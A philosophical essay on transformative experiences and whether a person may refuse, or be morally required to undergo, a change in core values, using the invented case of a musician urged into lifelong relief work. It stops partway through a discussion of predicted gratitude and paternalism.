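# The right to refuse transformative experiences, and whether morality can demand them

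## The question and the terms it needs

Some experiences teach people things they could not have learned any other way and also change what they care about most. The philosopher L. A. Paul calls these transformative experiences. Having a first child is the usual example, but emigrating, going to war or starting a very different career can also be transformative. Philosophers have mostly argued about whether a person can rationally choose such an experience when she can know so little about it beforehand. A smaller, newer debate in ethics is about whether other people may push her towards such a change or hold her back from it, whether she may refuse it, and whether morality can require it of her.

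Ana, an invented example, is a professional musician in her thirties. She chose music for herself, against some advice, and her friendships, her days and her idea of a good life have grown up around it. A friend who works in disaster relief tells her that she ought to give up music and do his kind of work for the rest of her working life. The need is real and Ana would be good at the work, so over thirty years she would help to save a good many lives. Nobody is forcing her, and she has harmed no one by playing. Her friend adds that she would soon stop missing music, because people who do this work come to care about other things. He means this as reassurance, but it is the oddest part of the proposal, because he is telling Ana not to worry about losing what she loves on the grounds that she will stop loving it.

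Ana should start with the factual question of whether relief work would change her in the way her friend predicts or would only be hard and sad. If it would only be hard, she can treat it like any other large sacrifice. If it would change her, she has to ask what such a life is worth to her, given that she can't sample it first and would judge it afterwards by different values. She also has to ask whether her friend's promise that she'd be glad counts for anything. Next she should consider whether he may press her to go, and by what means. After that she can ask whether she may refuse, whether the good she would do is great enough to make going a duty anyway, and whether she would wrong herself by going. The order matters because, for instance, she must know whether she has a right to refuse before she can know whether a duty to help overrides it.

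### Transformative experiences and choices

Paul's definition has two parts, and an experience can meet one without the other. An experience is epistemically transformative ("epistemic" means having to do with knowledge) when it gives someone knowledge of what something is like that only the experience can give. Paul (2014), in *Transformative experience*, used the example of first tasting durian, a pungent fruit. Friends may tell you that it smells like dead rats, or that people either love or despise it, but you still won't know what it tastes like or how much you would value tasting it (Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science). Paul (2015), in *What You Can’t Expect When You’re Expecting*, illustrated why more study wouldn't help with a thought experiment from the philosopher Frank Jackson. A brilliant neuroscientist called Mary has lived since birth in a colourless cell and knows all the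 science of colour. When she walks out and sees something red, she still learns what seeing red is like.

Trying durian need not change much else about a person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Transformative Experience* likewise treats a first taste of Vegemite, the Australian yeast spread, as probably only epistemically transformative.

An experience is personally transformative when it changes someone's core preferences, values or outlook. *Transformative experience and the right to revelatory autonomy* (Akhlaghi 2022) gives everyday examples, including starting a career, taking a university course and reading moving literature. Reading is perhaps the most useful example because it shows that an experience can be personally transformative without being a new kind of experience. Someone who has read hundreds of novels may finish one more and find that her priorities have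 changed.

A transformative experience in the full sense is both epistemically and personally transformative, and for most people having a first child is one. Paul argues that someone who has never had a child can't work out from her other experiences what having her own will be like, and that the experience often replaces a parent's core preferences with very different ones. Paul limits the claim to most people, since some parents get roughly what they expected.

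Paul (2019), in *Précis of “Transformative Experience”*, explains how new knowledge can change a person's values. Once someone knows what an experience is like, she can imagine situations that involve it, which she couldn't do before. She learns more by imagining them, and some of what she learns changes what she values. Paul (2022) describes a real case in *At the Still Point of the Turning World*. Before Karl Marlantes, a decorated US Marine, fought in Vietnam, he could know that battle would be awful, but not how it would be awful. In combat he learned that he could enjoy killing, and he learned what the men beside him would give up for one another. He lost his naive ideas of honour and patriotism and, in Paul's account, came home with a different sense of what his life was for. Ana's years among the dead and injured, in a close team, might change her in a similar way.

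They might also change her more slowly and less dramatically. The Stanford entry says a change in values may accompany the new knowledge without resulting from it, and the Open Encyclopedia lists the order of the two changes as an open empirical question. Ana's change would count as transformative either way, as long as both her knowledge and her values changed. It would also be hard to undo. She could resign from the relief organisation after ten years, but she would still know what she had seen.

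A transformative choice is a choice whether to have a transformative experience. Akhlaghi confines the term to voluntary changes and excludes those that merely befall people, whether as a side effect of their own acts or through no act of theirs. Akhlaghi, and Silver (2026) in *Don't Tell Me to Change*, sometimes use "making a transformative choice" to mean accepting the experience, which seems to imply that a person who refuses has not made one. It is clearer to say that a person who refuses has also made a transformative choice. Refusal has large effects too. As Paul points out, people who decide against children go on to have very different experiences from the ones they would have had as parents.

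Two earlier philosophers each had roughly half of this idea. David Lewis, in *What Experience Teaches* (1988), argued that knowing what an experience is like means being able to remember, imagine and recognise it, rather than knowing a fact. Edna Ullmann-Margalit, in *Big Decisions* (2006), was concerned with the change in the person. She compared the theory of rational choice to Newton's physics, since both work for middle-sized cases and fail for the very small and the very large. Oxford University Press's blog post *Transformative choice and "Big Decisions"* (2021) gives planning the week's shopping as an example of a medium decision, and taking one of several identical boxes of corn flakes off the shelf as a small one. A big decision alters the beliefs and desires from which a person reasons, so she can't use them to settle it in the ordinary way. Ullmann-Margalit said that people "opt"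 in such cases, and hoped that they could at least opt reasonably. In one footnote she imagines institutions that encourage people to "follow the path of Mother Theresa", which is not far from what Ana's friend has in mind. In *Transformative Experience* (2024), a survey of the field, Villiger credits Paul with joining the two halves.

### What a right is

Moral rights are rights that people have whether or not any law recognises them. The word "right" covers several different relations between people, which the American law professor Wesley Newcomb Hohfeld distinguished in the 1910s. Moral philosophers still use his distinctions.

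A privilege is the absence of a duty to do otherwise. Ana has a privilege to remain a musician if she has no duty to stop being one. This gives her limited protection, because a privilege puts nobody else under any duty. Her friend could nag her about relief work every evening for a year without violating her privilege.

A claim right puts a duty on someone else (or, if people can have duties to themselves, on the person who holds the right). If Ana has a claim right that her friend not lie to her about what the work is like, then he has a duty to her not to lie, and if he lies he wrongs her in particular. The right and the duty are the same relation, described from two sides. This is why Akhlaghi can infer directly from a right to make transformative choices that everyone else has a duty not to interfere. *Is There a Right to Revelatory Autonomy?* (Duarte d'Almeida and MacDonald 2025) describes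 this step as resting on that logical link alone.

A power is the ability to change who owes what to whom. Ana uses one if she signs a five-year contract with the relief organisation, because signing gives her a duty to turn up that she didn't have before. She uses another if she tells her friend to keep arguing with her, because this releases him from any duty he had to drop the subject.

These are easy to confuse. Ana's friend might tell her that she has no right to refuse, meaning that she has a duty to go, and Ana might answer that she does, meaning that nobody may make her go. Both could be correct, because he is denying a privilege and she is asserting a claim right. Many people think something similar about voting, that a citizen may have a duty to vote and also a right not to be forced to.

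Silver notes that Akhlaghi never specifies which kind of right he has in mind, and suspects that there is more than one. Silver identifies a privilege, since the person choosing has no duty to avoid the experience, and a power, since her choice seems to put others under a duty not to interfere. That duty seems to correspond to a claim right, at least if others had it before she chose.

### How a right can give way

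People waive a right when they freely give it up. If Ana asks her friend to try his hardest to talk her into relief work, she waives any claim she had against his pressure, so he does not wrong her by applying it. Waiving a right differs from not using it. If Ana went to work for the relief organisation without promising anything, she would keep her privilege to stay at home and could use it the next morning. Silver uses "waive" more loosely. He writes that Sarah Connor, the heroine of the film *The Terminator*, whose future son is to save humanity, perhaps should "waive" her right not to have him, by which he means that she should have him.

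People forfeit a right when they lose it by doing wrong, even if they want to keep it. Silver's examples are criminals, whom a society may imprison partly to reform them, and bullies, whose way of living violates other people's rights. Ana does not seem to have done anything like this. Silver also writes of morality asking people to "forfeit" their right to stay as they are. If the request rests only on the good they could do, "waive" is the better word, because they have done nothing to lose the right.

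When stronger reasons outweigh a right, its holder still has it and it still counts. Imagine an epidemic that only Ana could stop, and only by taking up the work for life. Her friend might then be justified in pushing her much harder than he otherwise could, but he would owe her an explanation afterwards and probably an apology. He would owe her neither if she had waived or forfeited the right. Akhlaghi considers a man who wants to go on a killing spree to find out who he would become. He argues that the man has a right to make transformative choices, but that the wrongness of killing outweighs it. Many readers will find it more natural to say that the man forfeits the right, or that it never covered killing. Akhlaghi can't easily agree, because on his account others may interfere only if the right is outweighed, and that condition is too narrow if people can also forfeit the right.

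### The rights in dispute

Akhlaghi's paper began the argument about rights over transformative choices. He claims that each person has a right to revelatory autonomy, a moral right to decide for herself to discover who she will become by making a transformative choice. He counts rational persuasion as interference with that choice, along with force, coercion and manipulation. Duarte d'Almeida and MacDonald reply that there is no such new right, because it would cover choices it shouldn't and miss others it should. They agree with Akhlaghi, though, that people are justified in interfering less often than they think. Silver accepts Akhlaghi's right and adds its opposite, a right to self-affirmative autonomy, which lets a person affirm who she has been by declining to change. Ana needs Silver's right, because her friend wants her to change. She would appeal to Akhlaghi's if she wanted to join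 the relief teams and her fellow musicians tried to stop her.

Silver connects the right to refuse with two older topics in moral philosophy. One is the demandingness objection, the complaint that a moral theory requires too much of people. Its most common target is act consequentialism, the view that people should always do whatever has the best results. Many philosophers think this view requires people to give far more to charity than almost anyone does.

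A duty to oneself is a duty that a person owes to herself, as she might owe one to somebody else. If Ana has a duty to herself not to lightly abandon the person she has made of herself, she could do a great deal of good in relief work and still wrong herself by going. Philosophers disagree about whether anyone can be bound by a duty from which she could apparently release herself.

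## Judging whether a change is transformative and what it is worth

### What a person can know beforehand

Ana's friend has seen several people take up relief work and come to care about different things, and he assumes that she would too. He may be right, but whether an experience transforms someone depends partly on what she has already been through, so Ana has to judge her own case, not that of relief workers in general. Most of the philosophical argument on this point concerns parenthood, and one of Paul's early critics was a mother who had not found parenthood very surprising.

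Harman (2015), in *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, describes having a sister seven years younger, for whom she sometimes felt what a parent feels. Later a close friend had a baby, and Harman saw how it changed her friend's days and came to love the baby herself. When her own child arrived she felt a new kind of joy, but she had expected one, and loving the child felt much as she had imagined. Harman accepts that a woman can't know in advance whether her baby will sleep, or whether she will become depressed after the birth, but this is ordinary uncertainty about which of several things will happen. Paul's argument depends on the much stronger claim that she can't know what any of them would be like, which Harman thinks is false. Someone who has been depressed before knows a good deal about what it would be like to be depressed with a baby in the house.

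Krishnamurthy makes a related point in *We Can Make Rational Decisions to Have a Child* by imagining Mary, the colour scientist, in a pink room. Mary has still never seen red, but pink resembles red, so she can form a fair idea of whether she will like it. Krishnamurthy thinks that most people who have spent time around children are in a similar position. She sees parenthood as a bundle of experiences, such as caring for someone, playing with them and being angry with them, many of which people know from other relationships. Paul holds that these experiences are different in kind with a child of one's own, partly because parents go through hormonal changes that aunts and babysitters don't. Krishnamurthy answers that if differences like this are enough, people can't know beforehand what a chocolate ice cream will be like, since they have never eaten one on that day and in that mood. The comparison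 is a little hasty, because a niece differs from a daughter by more than one ice cream differs from another. But it does show that Paul needs a way to say how large the difference has to be.

Sharadin (2015) starts from the parts of parenthood that aren't feelings, such as losing sleep and being short of money. Graduate students know both well, and Sharadin argues that people can form reasonable expectations from such things and decide on that basis. People probably do reason this way, whether or not they should. Someone offered a yellow grape for the first time thinks of the green and red ones she has eaten. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science cites data suggesting that people base their estimates of a transformative option on the values they already have.

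Paul replied that if Harman knew what parenthood would be like, then having a child didn't transform her, because the experience that taught her had come earlier. This keeps Paul's definition intact, but it means we can't say that parenthood, or relief work, is transformative for everyone. If Ana once spent two years as an assistant on a burns ward, relief work might be hard for her without being very new. If she has never seen a dead body, it probably would be new. So her friend's experience of other recruits doesn't settle whether relief work would transform her. Ana can't fully settle it either, since on Paul's account she can't tell whether a new kind of experience will also change her values until she has had it.

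The answer also comes in degrees. The philosopher Amy Kind argues that imagining parenthood differs from imagining an evening's babysitting only in being harder, and that someone with a good imagination can work up from one to the other. Nomy Arpaly, also a philosopher, has less faith in people's imaginations but agrees that the ignorance can be overcome. She thinks people often miss details that never occurred to them. For example, few people have considered that if a giraffe drank coffee, the coffee would be cold by the time it reached the stomach. Other people are so sure they can imagine something that they dismiss the evidence, like relatives who don't believe a depressed person's account of depression. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which reports both views, they look weakest for extreme cases such as gaining or losing a sense. Relief work isn't as extreme as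 that. Ana could learn a lot by asking everyday questions about what the workers do between disasters, who they eat with and how often they see their families.

Villiger describes a meta-analysis by Mathony and Messerli (2022) that gives some evidence that people forecast their feelings about transformative outcomes about as well as their feelings about familiar ones, though they may be equally poor at both. Villiger also lists as an open question the point at which an experience becomes transformative, and some experiences have no such point. Havi Carel and Ian James Kidd describe cumulative transformations, in which no single episode changes the person much but all of them together do. If Ana's friend tells her that nobody is transformed by one month in the field, he may be right, but thirty years of such months could still transform her.

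Suppose the relief organisation tells Ana that 60 per cent of its long-term recruits say they came to love the work. Sarah Moss, a philosopher who writes about knowledge of probabilities, explains why Ana may not have a 60 per cent chance of loving it too. Imagine that half of all women who give birth call it miraculous, but only a tenth of those who decline an epidural do. A woman who is going to decline one doesn't have an even chance of a miraculous birth, and a woman who hasn't decided doesn't know that she has one. Similarly, nearly all of the recruits will have applied of their own accord, some after wanting to for years, whereas Ana would be going because a friend pressed her to, and giving up something she loves. Figures for reluctant musicians wouldn't solve the problem, since hardly any will have joined, and she doesn't know which of her own traits would turn out to matter.

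### Which changes reach the core self

For the work to be transformative in the full sense, it would also have to change Ana's core preferences or values. Psychologists have studied which ones people think are core. *The essential moral self* (Strohminger and Nichols, 2014) reports five online studies with American participants. In the first, 148 people each read one of five versions of a story about Jim, an accountant whose surgeons replace part of his brain after a car crash. In one version Jim thinks and acts as before. In the other four he loses either his ability to recognise objects, his desires, his memories from before the crash, or his moral conscience. Participants then rated the statement that the patient was still Jim, from 1 for complete agreement to 7 for complete disagreement. The average was 2.3 when he thought and acted as before, 2.7 when he couldn't recognise objects, 3.7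 when he had lost either his desires or his memories, and 4.8 when he had lost his conscience. Since 4 was the neutral point, only the loss of his conscience led people, on average, to doubt that he was Jim.

In three further studies, participants rated lists of traits. One group judged how much a pill that removed a single trait would change a person. Another judged which traits would go with a soul that moved into a new body. The last group imagined meeting a friend after forty years and judged how much each change in him had altered his true self. Higher numbers in the table mean people placed the trait closer to the self.

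| Kind of trait | Pill (209 people, scale 0–100) | Soul in a new body (318 people, scale 1–7) | Old friend (79 people, scale 0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral traits | 60.7 | 4.73 | 62.3 |
| Personality | 51.8 | not rated | 45.3 |
| Memories | 39.2 | 4.21 | 36.1 |
| Desires and preferences | 40.4 | 4.14 | 31.1 |
| Basic cognition | not rated | not rated | 38.1 |
| Perception | 37.7 | 2.36 | 29.7 |
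| Bodily traits | not rated | 2.19 | not rated |

In the remaining study, 118 people chose which trait in each of ten pairs was more likely to survive reincarnation. Each pair contained a moral trait and one that had little to do with morality. People chose honesty in 89 per cent of its pairings. They chose wholesomeness, the least popular moral trait, in 58.5 per cent, and creativity, the most popular of the other traits, in 46.6 per cent. Belief in souls or reincarnation did not affect the pattern.

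So if Ana's friend is asking her to change her moral values, he is asking her to change what most people regard as closest to the self. In the pill study, empathy with the suffering of others scored 64.3, against 35.5 for wanting to be a doctor and 29.5 for knowing how to play the piano. If relief work only replaced Ana's love of playing with a love of running field hospitals, the participants would probably say she was much the same woman. But if it changed her idea of what people owe one another, so that she saw an evening at a concert as time she should have given to the injured, they might say she had become someone else.

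These judgments are also about other people. Heiphetz, Strohminger and Young (2017) describe the participants as imagining changes in another person's traits, and Strohminger and Nichols suggest that desires and preferences may define people more to themselves than to others. A man who loses his taste for jazz might feel the loss more than his friends do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Molouki, Chen, Urminsky and Bartels (2020) also found that people put morality and personality at the centre, but they found that people treat a feature as central when they think much else about them depends on it, too. Someone who thinks that being a philosopher shapes how she lives will regard losing it as a drastic change. Ana's friendships and her days depend on music, so she has reason to count it as core even though strangers rank piano playing low.

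Molouki and colleagues also found that people see unwanted changes, and changes for the worse, as more drastic, because they expect to improve as they get older. This may partly explain Ana's quarrel with her friend. He thinks the change would be an improvement, so he sees it as a small break with who she is, while Ana sees a large one because she doesn't want it. They may both be describing the facts correctly. These findings are evidence of what people believe makes someone the same person, and those beliefs could be mistaken. But they explain why being asked to care about different things can feel more intrusive than being asked for money.

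### Why the ordinary sum breaks down

If Ana concludes that the work probably would change her, she still has to ask what it would be worth to her. Ordinarily she would do this by calculating an expected value. For each option, she lists the possible outcomes, multiplies the value of each by its probability and adds up the results. For example, she might value playing an outdoor concert at 10 on a fine evening and at 2 in the rain. With a 75 per cent chance of a fine evening, the concert's expected value is 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 2 = 8. If a night at home is worth 7 to her, she should play.

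Ana can supply those numbers because she has played in both kinds of weather. Paul argues that she can't supply them for relief work. According to Paul, a person finds the subjective value of an outcome (the value that living through it would have for her) by imagining it from the inside, and nobody can do this for a kind of experience she has never had. Paul stresses that this problem is worse than not knowing the odds. Decision theorists have rules for choosing without odds, such as taking the option whose worst result is least bad. A cautious diner in an unfamiliar restaurant follows that rule when she orders the steak, and she can do so because she has eaten both steak and bad fish. Someone who has never tasted Vegemite can't apply the rule to it, even if she lists "delicious" and "disgusting" as the possible results, because she doesn't know how delicious or how disgusting it would be.

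Ana might try to ignore the unknown value and decide by what she does know, such as the pay and the distance from her parents. Paul replies that the unknown value could be good or bad enough to outweigh all of those.

Ana's values would also change. Chang (2015) opens a paper on transformative choices with a joke about an angel who offers the head of a philosophy department wisdom, truth or ten million dollars. She chooses wisdom, sits staring at the table and finally says that she should have taken the money. She chose by one set of values and judged the choice by another, but the ordinary calculation uses only one. Some of Paul's critics reply that standard decision theory uses the values a person has when she chooses. By that rule, Ana should stay where she is. But the rule ignores the values she would hold during the thirty years she would live with the choice.

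Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015), in *Expecting the Unexpected*, argue that people can judge the value of a wholly new experience beforehand, even though they cannot know exactly what it will be like. They imagine a funfair with a "Mystery Closet" that is free to enter. The experience inside is so rare that hardly anyone has had it before, and every one of thousands of customers reports having valued it greatly. Mary has no idea what happens in the closet, but she has excellent evidence that she would value it, so it would be reasonable for her to go in. Harman reaches the same conclusion with a pair of mysterious boxes, one that everyone is glad to have opened and one that leaves everybody less happy. Dougherty and colleagues add that people can also learn the value of an experience by watching someone else have it. For example, they can see that a dog chasing gulls on a beach is enjoying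 itself without knowing what it is like to be a dog.

The closet example seems to settle the point of logic, and Paul accepted in correspondence that Mary could rationally rely on the other customers. But Paul replied that in the cases that matter, people disagree widely about what the experience was worth. Dougherty and colleagues agree that such evidence is hard to use, but deny that the newness of the experience has anything to do with it. In an example they borrow from Adam Elga, a stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a smaller tube of toothpaste out of a bag. Nobody can say precisely how likely it is that more toothpaste will follow, even though toothpaste is familiar.

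Ana's evidence is more like that for the bag than that for the closet. She has the organisation's figure and her friend's stories, and she will hear less from the people who hated the work and left. Relief work may also change her values, and nothing in the story suggests that the closet does this to its customers. A relief worker who is glad she went may be glad only because of the values the work gave her, and whether that gladness can justify the change is a separate question.

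Paul also thinks that someone who relies on other people's reports is no longer choosing from her own perspective. In her example, Sally has always believed that a child would make her happy, but decides against having one because survey data show that non-parents are better off. Some of the surveys Paul cites do point that way, though she calls the evidence mixed. Paul finds it bizarre that Sally's own feelings should drop out of the decision. Dougherty and colleagues disagree, since Sally has learned something new about whether her own preferences are likely to be satisfied. In a later reply to critics, Paul (2019) insists that a woman who has been told she will be happier as a mother still doesn't know what being a mother will be like. That is true, but it counts against Sally only if she needed to know it. Dougherty and colleagues have the stronger argument when the data are good and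 concern people like the person choosing. Villiger reports that Paul herself makes a similar exception, letting someone rely on science instead of imagination when the science is very accurate, as it is about the harm heroin does. Nobody has data that good on musicians who become relief workers.

Paul's argument is also narrower than its reputation suggests, which may be what matters most about it for Ana. Paul sets moral considerations aside and discusses people who decide mainly by what a life would be like for them. Krishnamurthy points out that some people don't decide that way. One of the last two members of a dying culture may have a child to keep the culture going, and someone else may adopt because she thinks she ought to help the destitute. Neither has to care much what parenthood will be like. Bykvist and Stefánsson, in *Epistemic Transformation and Rational Choice* (2017), call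 someone a "texture fetishist" if they judge outcomes almost entirely by how it feels to live through them.

Ana could join the relief teams because lives need saving, and consider it irrelevant how saving them feels. She wouldn't know what the experience would be like, but her decision wouldn't be irrational. So she can't dismiss her friend's moral appeal on the grounds that nobody can rationally choose a transformative life, though the appeal may be flawed in some other way.

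### Discovery, small steps and commitment

Paul suggests that people who can't tell whether they would like a new life ask instead whether they want to find out what it would be like and who they would become. If they do, they can rationally choose the change for the sake of the discovery, however it turns out, because the choice satisfies a preference they have now. If they don't, they can rationally stay as they are. Akhlaghi's right to revelatory autonomy takes its name from this idea.

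Few have accepted the proposal, and Villiger sets out the main objections. If the unknown subjective value of a life can swamp every other consideration, it should be able to swamp the value of discovery too, and Paul gives no reason why it can't. It is also unclear what sort of value discovery has. If it lies in the feeling of having a new experience, we can't know it beforehand any more than we can know the rest, and if it doesn't, it is just one more consideration to be swamped. Finally, a wish for discovery gives no reason to prefer one transformative option to another, since both offer it. Ana would face this last problem if she were also thinking of having a child.

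Discovery also looks like the wrong reason in many cases. A couple who had a baby to find out who they would become would be failing to consider the baby. Paul could answer that a couple who had one for their own happiness would be making the same mistake, so the problem isn't unique to discovery. *Choosing to be changed*, a paper on the ethics of such choices, objects specifically to making discovery the sole basis of the decision.

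It would be odd for Ana to go to an earthquake mainly to find out who she would become, because the people under the rubble would then be incidental to her reason for going.

Ullmann-Margalit's advice was more practical. She thought the reasonable way to make a big decision is to reduce the break with one's old life and keep a way back. A couple might live together before they marry. Ana could take a three-month placement, go on practising and ask her colleagues to keep her place open. The placement would also help her with the question of whether the work is new to her, because after three months she would be more like Harman with her friend's baby.

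A drawback of this advice is that small steps may lead Ana to a change she would have refused to make in one step, because each can alter the values by which she judges the next. The Stanford Encyclopedia leaves open whether a person could rationally take every small step when she couldn't rationally make the whole change at once. A placement Ana wants in order to find something out seems different from one her friend proposes because he expects it to weaken her resistance, even if both are equally long and in the same camp.

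In the usual examples, an event that follows the choice, such as the birth of a child, changes the person. Chang is interested in cases where the choosing itself changes her. When a person's reasons don't settle what she should do, she can commit herself to one option. On Chang's view, this commitment gives her an additional reason for that option and makes her the kind of person for whom it is the right choice. If Ana's reasons for music and for relief work leave the matter open, she can make herself a musician again by recommitting to music, and this would answer the question as much as going would.

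Chang's theory avoids the problem of the unknown value, since Ana doesn't need to know what relief work is like to commit herself to it. But the theory only applies when her other reasons don't settle the choice, and Ana's friend thinks the lives she could save do settle it. It also depends on the disputed view that people can create reasons by an act of will. It does fit well with the fact that nobody else can make the commitment for Ana. Agnes Callard's rival account, on which people work their way towards values they only half grasp, is more relevant to what Ana owes herself.

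### Weighing present and future selves

Richard Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), extends the ordinary expected-utility calculation. He treats a person as a series of selves at different times, each with its own values. He gives each self a weight and adds up their weighted valuations, much as a committee might combine its members' preferences. When it is uncertain how someone's values will change, he would use evidence about how other people's values have changed.

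Ana's case makes a simple example. Say that she now values a life in music at 8 and a life in relief work at 3. If she goes and the work changes her, she will value the relief life at 9. If she stays, she will go on valuing music at 8. Let *w* be the weight on her present self, between 0 and 1, so that her future self gets 1 − *w*. The two options then score as follows:

- Staying: 8*w* + 8(1 − *w*) = 8
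- Changing: 3*w* + 9(1 − *w*) = 9 − 6*w*

Changing is the better choice only if 9 − 6*w* is more than 8, so Ana's present self must have a weight *w* below 1/6, which is very little. Pettigrew's method can also include past selves, which weakens her friend's case. Suppose that Ana gives equal weight to every year, with fifteen years as a musician behind her and thirty as a relief worker ahead, and that her past selves shared her present values. Her musical selves then have a third of the weight, and changing scores 7.

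So far the sum treats the change as certain. If Ana has only a 60 per cent chance of taking to the work, and would otherwise go on valuing it at 3, her future self's valuation averages 0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 3 = 6.6. Changing now scores 3*w* + 6.6(1 − *w*) = 6.6 − 3.6*w*, which is below 8 whatever the weight. If *p* is the chance that she takes to the work, changing scores above 8 only when *p*(1 − *w*) is greater than 5/6, so even if her present self's valuation had no weight, *p* would have to be more than about 83 per cent.

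Being able to go back slightly strengthens the case for changing. Suppose Ana could return to music if the work didn't suit her, and that both her present and her future self would value that outcome at 7, because she would have lost some time and some engagements. Changing then scores 8.2 − 3.6*w*, and is the better choice if *w* is below 1/18. So Ullmann-Margalit's advice helps only a little unless Ana gives almost no weight to what she values now. The figures are invented, and they leave out the people Ana would rescue, except so far as she cares about them. They show only how strongly the result depends on *w* and on the chance that she changes.

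The comparison is also valid only if the two selves use the same scale. Relief workers may score more generously. If Ana's changed self rated everything one point higher than the musician would, her 9 would be worth 8 on the musician's scale. Changing would then score 8 − 5*w*, and staying would score higher at any weight above zero. There is evidence that such comparisons are difficult. Villiger, quoting Carel and colleagues, notes that people with paraplegia, kidney failure or cancer rate their own well-being higher than healthy people do when they imagine being in that condition. The healthy people may be imagining badly, the patients may have adjusted their scale, or both. Pettigrew proposes a way to align the scales of different selves, but it is still disputed whether any such method succeeds.

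Paul's main objection, which she made in 2022, would stand even if the scales matched. She thinks that Pettigrew treats a person's future selves as if they were other people. A committee can reasonably outvote one of its members, because the others are separate people with claims of their own. Ana is deciding whether to be a musician or a relief worker, not sharing out benefits between the two. Derek Parfit, a British philosopher of personal identity, described a young Russian socialist, heir to a fortune, who asks his wife to regard him as no longer existing if he ever loses his ideals. If Ana thinks of the relief worker in that way, she has no self-interested reason to give that woman any weight, and *w* is 1. If she thinks of the relief worker as her own older and better-informed self, *w* might be quite low. Pettigrew's formula can't produce a total without an answer to this question.

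Suppose, though, that Pettigrew had answered every objection, and that the sum favoured Ana's going by 8.4 to 8, with a weight of 1/10 on her present self and no doubt that she would change. Her friend could do the same arithmetic and learn something about what was good for her, but that would give him no authority over her. A doctor who can prove that an operation would benefit a patient still needs her consent, and a cousin who can prove that a woman would have been happier with the man she turned down may not accept him on her behalf.

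Somebody also has to choose the weight. If the friend sets it at 1/10, he has already decided that what Ana cares about now should hardly count, which is what they disagree about. If Ana chooses it, the total mostly reflects how far she has already decided to stand by her present values. And if she has a right to refuse, she has it even when the total favours going, since otherwise the right would add nothing to the sum.

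## Whether being glad afterwards justifies a change

Even if Ana distrusts the arithmetic, she may be moved by her friend's earlier claim that people who do relief work stop missing what they gave up. In slightly stronger terms, he is promising that she will be glad she went. People make themselves the same promise about much smaller things, such as going for a run on a cold evening, and it often helps them.

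Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, uses "glad" for a preference, which need not come with any pleasant feeling. Someone is glad she did something if, all things considered, she prefers having done it to what would have happened otherwise. A relief worker can be glad in this sense at the end of a terrible day. With that meaning, the friend's argument goes as follows:

1. If Ana goes, she will later prefer having gone.
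2. That preference will be reasonable, and she will by then be no worse informed, and no worse a judge of value, than she is now.
3. If someone will reasonably prefer something later, from a position no worse than her present one, she should prefer it now.
4. So Ana should prefer to go now, and she should go.

The second step rules out crude cases. Harman imagines a drug that makes people choose disastrously and feel pleased about it, and an expedition on which misleading evidence convinces the explorer that she has made a great discovery. Both people would be glad afterwards, but this gives them no reason to take the drug or go on the expedition. Ana's friend, by contrast, expects her to see the work clearly and to value it.

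Harman also notes that the prediction holds only for someone who makes the choice. If Ana stays at home, she will never have the preference described in the first step. So at best the argument could support a decision to go that she had already made, but her friend wants to use it to persuade her to go.

### When the gladness is reasonable and the choice was not

Harman rejects the third step, which she calls Reflection for Desires, because what it is reasonable to prefer can change. It depends partly on whom a person loves and what sort of person she has become. The step looks plausible because a similar principle seems to hold for beliefs. If Ana knows that tomorrow, with better evidence, she will reasonably believe that a bridge was closed today, she should believe now that it is closed. Beliefs differ from preferences because they always aim at the truth, and whether the bridge is closed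 today won't have changed by tomorrow.

Harman's clearest example is a fourteen-year-old who is thinking of having a baby. If she has one, she will love the child and won't wish she had waited, even if she admits that waiting would have made her life much better. Harman thinks this preference would be perfectly reasonable. But it would be reasonable because of her love for a particular child, and before she conceives there is no such child to love. So she should wait, even if she knows that she would reasonably be glad to have had the baby.

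If she does wait, she will probably have a different child in her twenties and be glad about that. The friend's reasoning would then support both conceiving now and waiting. Harman argues that choosing whichever option would make her more glad doesn't solve the problem, because a worse choice can produce stronger gladness. In Harman's example, a mother of four can barely support her family and knows that a fifth child would make them all considerably worse off. If she has the child, she will find the thought of its not existing unbearable. If she doesn't, she will feel only the mild satisfaction of having been prudent.

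Ana isn't being asked to have a child, so she is more like another of Harman's characters, who is considering joining the Army Reserves in peacetime. This person now doesn't mind being lazy and likes her tendency to challenge authority. She knows that the army would make her tough and respectful, and that she would come to value those traits. Harman thinks that this is no reason to join, though she admits that the mistake is harder to see here. One could object that her counterexamples all involve love for a particular person, and that the principle might hold everywhere else. Harman replies that once the general principle has failed, nothing supports a narrower version of it. That seems a little hasty, since a principle can have a real exception. But her explanation does cover the recruit, because someone may reasonably value the character she has without having had any reason, beforehand,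 to acquire it.

Harman still thinks that "I'll be glad I did it" is usually good reasoning. Deciding one evening whether to work on a paper or go to the cinema, she saw that she would be glad the next day if she had worked. She would be glad for the same reason that she should work, which was that working was the better way to spend the evening. Her future gladness was a sign of a reason that already existed. Future gladness is not a reliable sign when it would come from attachment to someone, or from being unable to identify with the person one would otherwise have been.

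Ana can therefore ask her friend why she would be glad. If he says that people would be alive who would otherwise have died, that is a reason to change, and it is as good a reason today as it will be in ten years. He could give it without promising that she would be glad. If he says that she would no longer care much about music, he has only described the change. Probably both would be true, and neither of them could say how much each would contribute to her gladness. The promise is still useful for judging the size of the sacrifice, because thirty years of work that she hated would be a far greater sacrifice than thirty years of work that she came to love.

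### Promising gladness to someone else

Ana's friend is making a prediction about someone else, which raises a problem that people choosing for themselves, as in Harman's cases, don't have. *Transforming Others* (Howard 2015) discusses parents who tell a child that she'll be glad they made her take piano lessons. Such parents are usually trying to show that the lessons are a permissible way to treat her, even if they aren't the best use of her time.

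Howard takes a cautionary example from the journalist A. J. Liebling. An old clown from the Fratellini circus family explained on French television why there were so few good young clowns. He said gratefully that his father had broken his legs when he was a boy so that he would walk comically, and that some people now disapproved of doing this. The father could have predicted that his son would be glad, but hardly anyone would say that this made it permissible to break the boy's legs.

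Gerald Dworkin and John Rawls disagree about what to make of predictions of later approval. Dworkin thought of parental authority as a wager that the child will one day see the wisdom of what the parents did. Rawls imagined a psychiatrist whose treatment would make a patient give up a philosophical belief and later approve of the treatment. He thought her approval would do nothing to justify the treatment, because the psychiatrist could explain her approval only by saying that he had treated her.

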